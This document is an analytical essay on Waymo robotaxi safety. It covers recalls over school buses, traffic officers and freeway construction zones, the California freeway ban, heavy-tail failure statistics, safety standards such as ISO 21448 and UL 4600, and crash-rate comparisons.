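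Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers is hard to check. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 tickets for passing buses when Waymo had 24, about 0.34% of them. Waymo's cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.34% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Waymo has said only that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" nationwide, as Blad reports. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each car, which is needed to calculate a rate.

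Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, noted that about 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo kept getting them. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. But Waymo can correct every car with a single update, so it has less excuse for repeating a mistake than 7,000 separate drivers would. Pickford also told the Tribune that Waymo must have known about the passes, because it had paid every ticket on time.

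Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called the September incident in Atlanta an "edge case", according to Baron. The term fits the car's view of the bus from the side street, but stopped school buses are common. By Waymo's count, its cars encounter thousands of them a week.

### The officer who disappeared from view

In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to people directing traffic, following a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were controlling traffic by hand. The Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), published by the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, is the source for this account of the filing. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars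 over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirms the main points.

The car responded correctly at first and then moved too soon, as in the bus case in Atlanta. It needed to retain the instruction when it could no longer detect the person who gave it, and training on more pictures of police officers would not teach it to do that. Uber's software had similarly discarded a pedestrian's past positions in Tempe.

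Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash. The remedy must include a limit on how long an instruction lasts, because an officer may also walk away without signalling. The car may repeat the crash if the limit is too short, and will block a junction that everyone else is using normally if it is too long. Waymo has not said how the new version determines when an instruction expires.

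### Whose instructions count

A car can treat most pedestrians as people to avoid, but it has to obey someone who is directing traffic, even when the lights or lane markings say otherwise. To do so, the software needs to answer four questions:

- Does this person have the authority to direct traffic?
- Is the signal meant for this car or for the next lane?
- Does the movement mean stop, go or turn?
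- Is the instruction still in force?

Clothing helps mainly with the first. A police uniform or reflective jacket suggests authority, as does a hand-held stop sign. But cyclists and delivery workers also wear reflective jackets, and a driver who waves traffic around a fresh crash may be in a T-shirt.

Some invented numbers show how much the clothes can matter. Suppose 2% of people in reflective jackets beside a road are directing traffic, compared with 0.01% of people in ordinary clothes. Suppose also that 90% of those directing traffic make repeated arm movements towards the cars, while only 1% of everyone else does. For someone in a reflective jacket who makes such movements, the probability of directing traffic is

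(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 65%

For someone in ordinary clothes who makes the same movements, it is only 0.9%. A car that relied on these two cues would probably obey the road worker and ignore the driver in the T-shirt. Other evidence, such as a damaged car across the lane or a dead traffic light, should raise the 0.9% considerably. The software also must not obey everyone in a reflective jacket, because a prankster could then wear one to stop the car.

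The cue is useful only if the detector picks it up in time. A car braking gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph, including half a second to react. The fused lidar and camera detector built by Ma and colleagues failed on police officers more than 30 metres away, although Waymo's may be much better. Reflective workwear also caused the automatic braking in some ordinary cars to miss a mannequin altogether, so clothing that identifies someone directing traffic can also make them harder to detect.

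Software takes longer to interpret gestures than clothes. A raised palm may be an order to stop or the middle of a wave, so the software has to track the arm across several images. It also has to estimate which way the person is facing, because an officer who beckons one lane forward is often holding another back.

### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo opened its freeway service in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix missed ramp-closure signs and drove into construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco area entered lanes where work was under way. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade says his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it, and that he feared he and his fiancée would die.

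In the recall that followed in June, Waymo said the car might fail to recognise the construction zone, give too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Training on more pictures of cones and closure signs could help with the first cause but not the second, in which a car may recognise the cones and still drive between them because the open lane looks more dangerous.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and resumed them in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The officers were creating a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. One officer had to swerve in front of the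 Waymo car to slow it down.

In a traffic break, an officer also instructs drivers, but with a car instead of arm signals. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls that he did not know what a traffic break was when he first encountered one, but common sense told him to stay behind the police. He thinks Waymo's cars avoid obstacles well enough that this one might not have hit anyone, but he sees the danger as workers farther along who may be treating the road as closed.

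California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, saying the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV's strongest point was that the November incidents came after Waymo had already taken corrective action and accepted an earlier restriction. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 were "largely isolated" and had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

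According to AutoSpies, the new recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Eleven incidents in 40 days are hard to describe as isolated. The summer's changes may still have had some effect, because Waymo expanded its service area in August and has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove before and after.

The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the agency has not published a numerical standard. Test driving alone would take a long time to supply that evidence. If the test cars covered a tenth of the fleet's earlier freeway mileage, they would average one incident every 36 days at the old rate. They would need about 109 days without an incident to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen.

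### Waymo's other recalls

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counts the school-bus recall as Waymo's fourth in two years. The table lists that recall, the one before it and the four after it.

| Filed | Fault | Cars | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Update finished in December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update finished on 17 November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing it |
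| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim update by 20 April 2026 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Nearly 3,900 | Freeway rides resumed in July 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No update yet; freeway rides suspended |
| November 2026 | Moving off after losing sight of an officer | 4,488 | Update finished on 6 November 2026 |

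In three of the six cases, Waymo had finished the update before it filed the recall. Federal law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even after fixing it, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes months after fixing problem*. A long list of recalls therefore partly reflects Waymo's reporting of its faults, and the dates are more informative than the number of recalls.

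The barrier recall is the closest to a plain perception failure, because the software sometimes failed to detect thin objects. This led to at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024. In the flood recall, by contrast, the cars could detect the water but did not always stop for it. On 20 April 2026 an empty car entered a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it away. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

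## How much danger remains after the known cases are fixed

Each of Waymo's six recalls since May 2025 addressed a mistake its cars had already made on the road. The safety gained from such fixes depends on how many other kinds of failure the cars have yet to encounter. Koopman has warned since 2018 that there may be far too many to fix one at a time.

### Why the number of failure types matters

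In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman criticises what he calls "drive/fail/fix" development, in which engineers drive the cars until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. This works if a few types of failure cause most of the harm, because the cars soon encounter all of them. But if the harm comes from a huge number of types, each extremely rare, the next failure will nearly always be a new one. Koopman calls this pattern, the long tail described earlier, a heavy tail.

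Suppose two fleets each fail once per 100,000 miles, but for different reasons.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Types of failure | 10 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each type | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Failures in the first 10 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Types seen by then | All 10, about ten times each | About 100, nearly all of them once |
| Future failures removed by fixing every type seen | Nearly all | About 1% |
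| Failures in the next 10 million miles | Almost certainly none | About 99 |

The chance that a given type has not appeared after m miles is e^(−m ÷ L), where L is the average distance between its occurrences. After 10 million miles, that chance is about 1 in 22,000 for each of fleet A's types and 99% for each of fleet B's. Fleet B would have to drive about 690 million miles to encounter half of its types. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, fleet B would have encountered only 24% of its types.

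In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) made the same comparison with larger numbers. He imagined a billion miles of testing, with one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there were 100,000 kinds of surprise, fixing every kind that appeared would raise the average distance between surprises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

This shows what follows if driving resembles fleet B, but not whether it does. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world.

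### Estimating what has not yet appeared

A fleet's own failure records can help to answer that question. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, now called the Good-Turing estimate, that grew out of his wartime work with Alan Turing:

share of future failures that will be of unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all failures seen

The estimate works because each recorded failure can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the rest of the record. If its type occurred only once, the rest of the record contains no other example, so it would have counted as new. The share of such failures therefore approximates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type.

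In Fleet A, almost certainly no type has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is 0 ÷ 100 = 0. In Fleet B, about 99 types have occurred once, so the estimate is 99 ÷ 100 = 99%, which is correct. A real fleet would probably fall in between. If four types had occurred 15 times each and 40 others once each, the estimate would be 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. Fixing all 44 would then remove about 60% of future failures.

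The estimate assumes that failures are independent. If one Halloween parade confuses 20 taxis, the record contains 20 failures of a single type from one event. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same, but a new city or software release can introduce new types of failure. It also depends on engineers noticing the failures. If the cars pass a hundred wheelchair users without detecting them and nobody finds out, the estimate will probably be too low.

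The result also depends on how engineers define a type. A type as broad as "pedestrian in unusual clothing" will soon appear many times, but if types are as narrow as "person in a green inflatable dinosaur costume at dusk", nearly every one will appear only once. Ideally, a type contains all the failures that one fix removes, but engineers can learn which failures those are only by testing the fix on new examples.

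The near-complete fix for fleet A also assumes that engineers need only one example of each type to fix it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing estimate to situations that a model has seen too few times to handle reliably. If engineers needed ten examples of each type, fleet A would have enough for only about half its types after 10 million miles.

Finally, the formula counts a scraped bumper and a death equally. Koopman imagines a training set of a million lottery tickets and compares severe crashes to jackpots, which the set would almost certainly not include.

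### New combinations of ordinary features

An edge case can be a new combination of familiar things, as with the worker holding a stop sign. Koopman also asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Many training sets include raincoats, boots and red lights, but perhaps not together.

Two hundred ordinary features, such as "raincoat", "wet road" and "person seen from behind", form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, which is too many for any fleet to record enough examples of each.

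But most combinations probably cause no trouble. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post about this problem, argues that the large number of possible failures "doesn't make them likely, just numerous". That is a fair objection to counting combinations, because the danger depends on how often the ones that cause failures occur in total. The commenter's example of a realistic failure, software that mistakes a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it, closely resembles the crash in Tempe.

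### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

Two safety standards address hazards that developers have not yet discovered. One is the international standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers functional insufficiencies, including the one in the Cruise crash and most failures to recognise people.

The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. A triggering condition is the part of a scenario that sets off the dangerous behaviour. In the track tests with reflective clothing, the design limitation was that some cars could not recognise a person wearing it. The triggering condition was darkness, headlights and reflective strips together, and the dangerous behaviour was the failure to brake.

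*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers specify what the system should do and where it will operate.
2. They identify hazards and set acceptance criteria, which state how much remaining risk is tolerable.
3. They look for design limitations and triggering conditions, and estimate how often these would lead to harm.
4. If the risk is too high, they change the system and assess it again.
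5. They test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.
6. They evaluate the remaining risk and decide whether to release the system.

After release, developers monitor whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

Triggering conditions cluster, which makes risk harder to estimate. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that developers must account for this. Reflective workwear may be rare among pedestrians in general, but almost everyone working on a road at night wears it. A developer who applied the figure for all pedestrians to roadworks would badly underestimate the danger.

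For unknown scenarios, the standard relies on statistical testing. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). To show at 95% confidence that critical mishaps occur less often than once per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without one. Koopman suggests planning for a billion miles, which he equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. A major software change can make earlier miles less relevant.

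*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), which Koopman co-wrote, warns that if hazards have a heavy tail, developers might not be able to afford to find enough of the unknown ones, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggested the car was ready.

### UL 4600 and monitoring after release

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Autonomous Vehicles and Software Safety Engineering*, the summary of a talk by Koopman, traces the standard's origins to work at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre. The standard requires a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe in the conditions where it will operate. It also includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider.

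For hazards that nobody has thought of, UL 4600 relies largely on safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true. Suppose a developer claims that its cars detect 99.9% of pedestrians before coming within 30 metres of them. Engineers could measure the share of pedestrians the cars first detect at closer range. If that share rises above 0.1%, the claim is false and the developer must respond, even if no one has been hurt. As with data mining, this would leave out anyone the cars never detected.

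*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes one possible argument for releasing a car before its developers have found every edge case. The developer promises to monitor unusual situations aggressively and to respond to near misses before a similar situation causes harm. The argument would also have to consider situations that affect many cars at once.

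The two imaginary fleets show when this argument holds. Suppose one failure in 100 injures someone. Fleet A would injure about one person in its first 10 million miles, and almost nobody after its engineers fixed the ten faults. Fleet B would keep injuring about one person every 10 million miles, because a near miss of one type would not help engineers anticipate the next. Monitoring could reveal this quickly, though, since fleet B's failure rate would hardly fall after a hundred fixes. A developer that publishes its total failure rate before and after a series of fixes therefore gives outsiders much better evidence than one that only lists the fixes.

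*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that industry standards still concentrate on identified hazards and assume that a human supervises the vehicle. That assumption fits automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, but not driverless taxis, where nobody on board can step in. But ordinary cars upload few recordings, so their makers may never learn that a car failed to detect someone whom the driver avoided.

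### Why many types may need only a few fixes

A detector trained on varied data can learn features that many unusual people share, so correcting one mistake may correct others. Suppose fleet B's 10,000 failure types fall into 200 families of 50, and fixing one type fixes its whole family. After 10 million miles, the fleet would have encountered about 79 of the families. Fixing those would remove 39% of future failures instead of 1%.

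Waymo's results in newer cities offer some support. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin and 87% fewer in the Atlanta area, compared with 82% fewer across all five of its cities. Software that only worked in situations its engineers had already fixed would probably have done worse on unfamiliar streets. But Waymo tests its cars in a city before opening there, and its taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Good results in a new city show that ordinary driving skills transfer, but they are weaker evidence of how the cars handle rare situations.

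The evidence on rare pedestrians is weaker. The detector in Jiang and colleagues' mining experiment almost completely failed on the rarest pedestrians even when trained on every available label, though a model trained on much broader data might do better. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior harder to remove because engineers can't easily tell which examples would change it.

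Using several kinds of sensor also makes failures less likely, because each has different weaknesses, but the benefit depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a camera misses 10% of people in unusual clothes and lidar misses 5%. If the errors are independent and the car responds when either sensor detects someone, it misses only 0.5%. If half of the people whom the lidar misses are behind parked vans, where the camera misses them too, the car misses at least 2.5%. If the software requires both sensors to detect the person, the car misses 14.5% even when the errors are independent. In ADAC's tests, some cars with both cameras and radar still had trouble with reflective workwear.

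The most persuasive reply to Koopman is that self-driving cars could make roads safer without handling every oddity. People crash in ordinary situations when they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A self-driving taxi that avoids most of those crashes could prevent far more injuries than it causes by misreading a costume.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's figures strongly support that reply where its taxis operate. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. The company counts seven crashes in which a pedestrian was injured, and estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 over the same distance, a reduction of 93%. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably between 84% and 97%.

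The company counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. It bases the crash rate for human drivers on police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human rate because it assumes people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, and the reduction would still be 89%.

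Waymo reported a 92% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in its latest peer-reviewed comparison (Kusano et al., 2025). The newer figures use the same method but have not been peer-reviewed.

In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made an independent comparison for IIHS. They read the companies' crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the results by city.

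| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those with a reported injury | Those a person would typically report to police |
| All cities | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more, from a small sample |

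IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure, but did not report pedestrian crashes separately. The two San Francisco figures differ widely, but the columns cover different kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may explain IIHS's lower figure there.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars are often empty. In a letter carried by The Verge Today (2026), Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objects that this lowers the injury rate without making the driving safer. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across several companies. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes in this comparison and in 66% of the human-driven ones. Among driverless crashes with someone on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the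 gap between driverless and human-driven crashes.

This matters for Waymo's overall injury figures, but hardly at all for pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the taxi is empty. Waymo also points out that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, and its airbags deploy with or without passengers.

Jang's preprint describes a separate problem with the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. In 46% of the reports that named a police agency, the description didn't mention police and the analysis classified the crash as not reportable. If IIHS's researchers relied on similar descriptions, they may have counted too few of Waymo's crashes. The IIHS researchers call their method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS also notes that other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

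Critics also consider the average human driver too low a standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo says it lacks mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. If careful drivers injured pedestrians at half the average rate, Waymo's seven crashes would compare with about 47 for those drivers, still a reduction of 85%.

Other limits are harder to quantify. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and its cities have little snow.

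### What a good average can hide

Waymo's main crash figures combine every software version since its driverless service began. The fleet averages about one pedestrian injury crash per 40 million miles. A faulty release that doubled this rate for 20 million miles would add half a crash on average, too few to detect in the total. The crash record therefore cannot show whether a particular fix worked.

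Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, such as when self-driving cars passed stopped school buses in Austin. Koopman warns that luck won't keep preventing crashes as fleets grow.

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes a similar problem in training. A failure that occurs in a tiny share of driving has almost no effect on the average error that training reduces, so training does little to correct it. The average distance between failures may look acceptable even though the car fails every time it meets that situation.

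The published pedestrian total does not separate children, wheelchair users or people in unusual clothes. Wheelchair users make up roughly one in 440 pedestrian labels in nuScenes. If they had the same share of the 93 injury crashes expected of human drivers over Waymo's entire mileage, only about 0.2 of those crashes would involve a wheelchair user. Even if Waymo's taxis were five times as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers are, the expected number of such crashes would be about one, with a 35% chance of none, so the overall 93% reduction could completely hide that danger.

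At that rate, Waymo would have to drive almost 4 billion miles without injuring a wheelchair user to show, at 95% confidence, that its taxis are safer for them than human drivers. A staged test with 125 wheelchair users could reveal a large gap in detection long before then.
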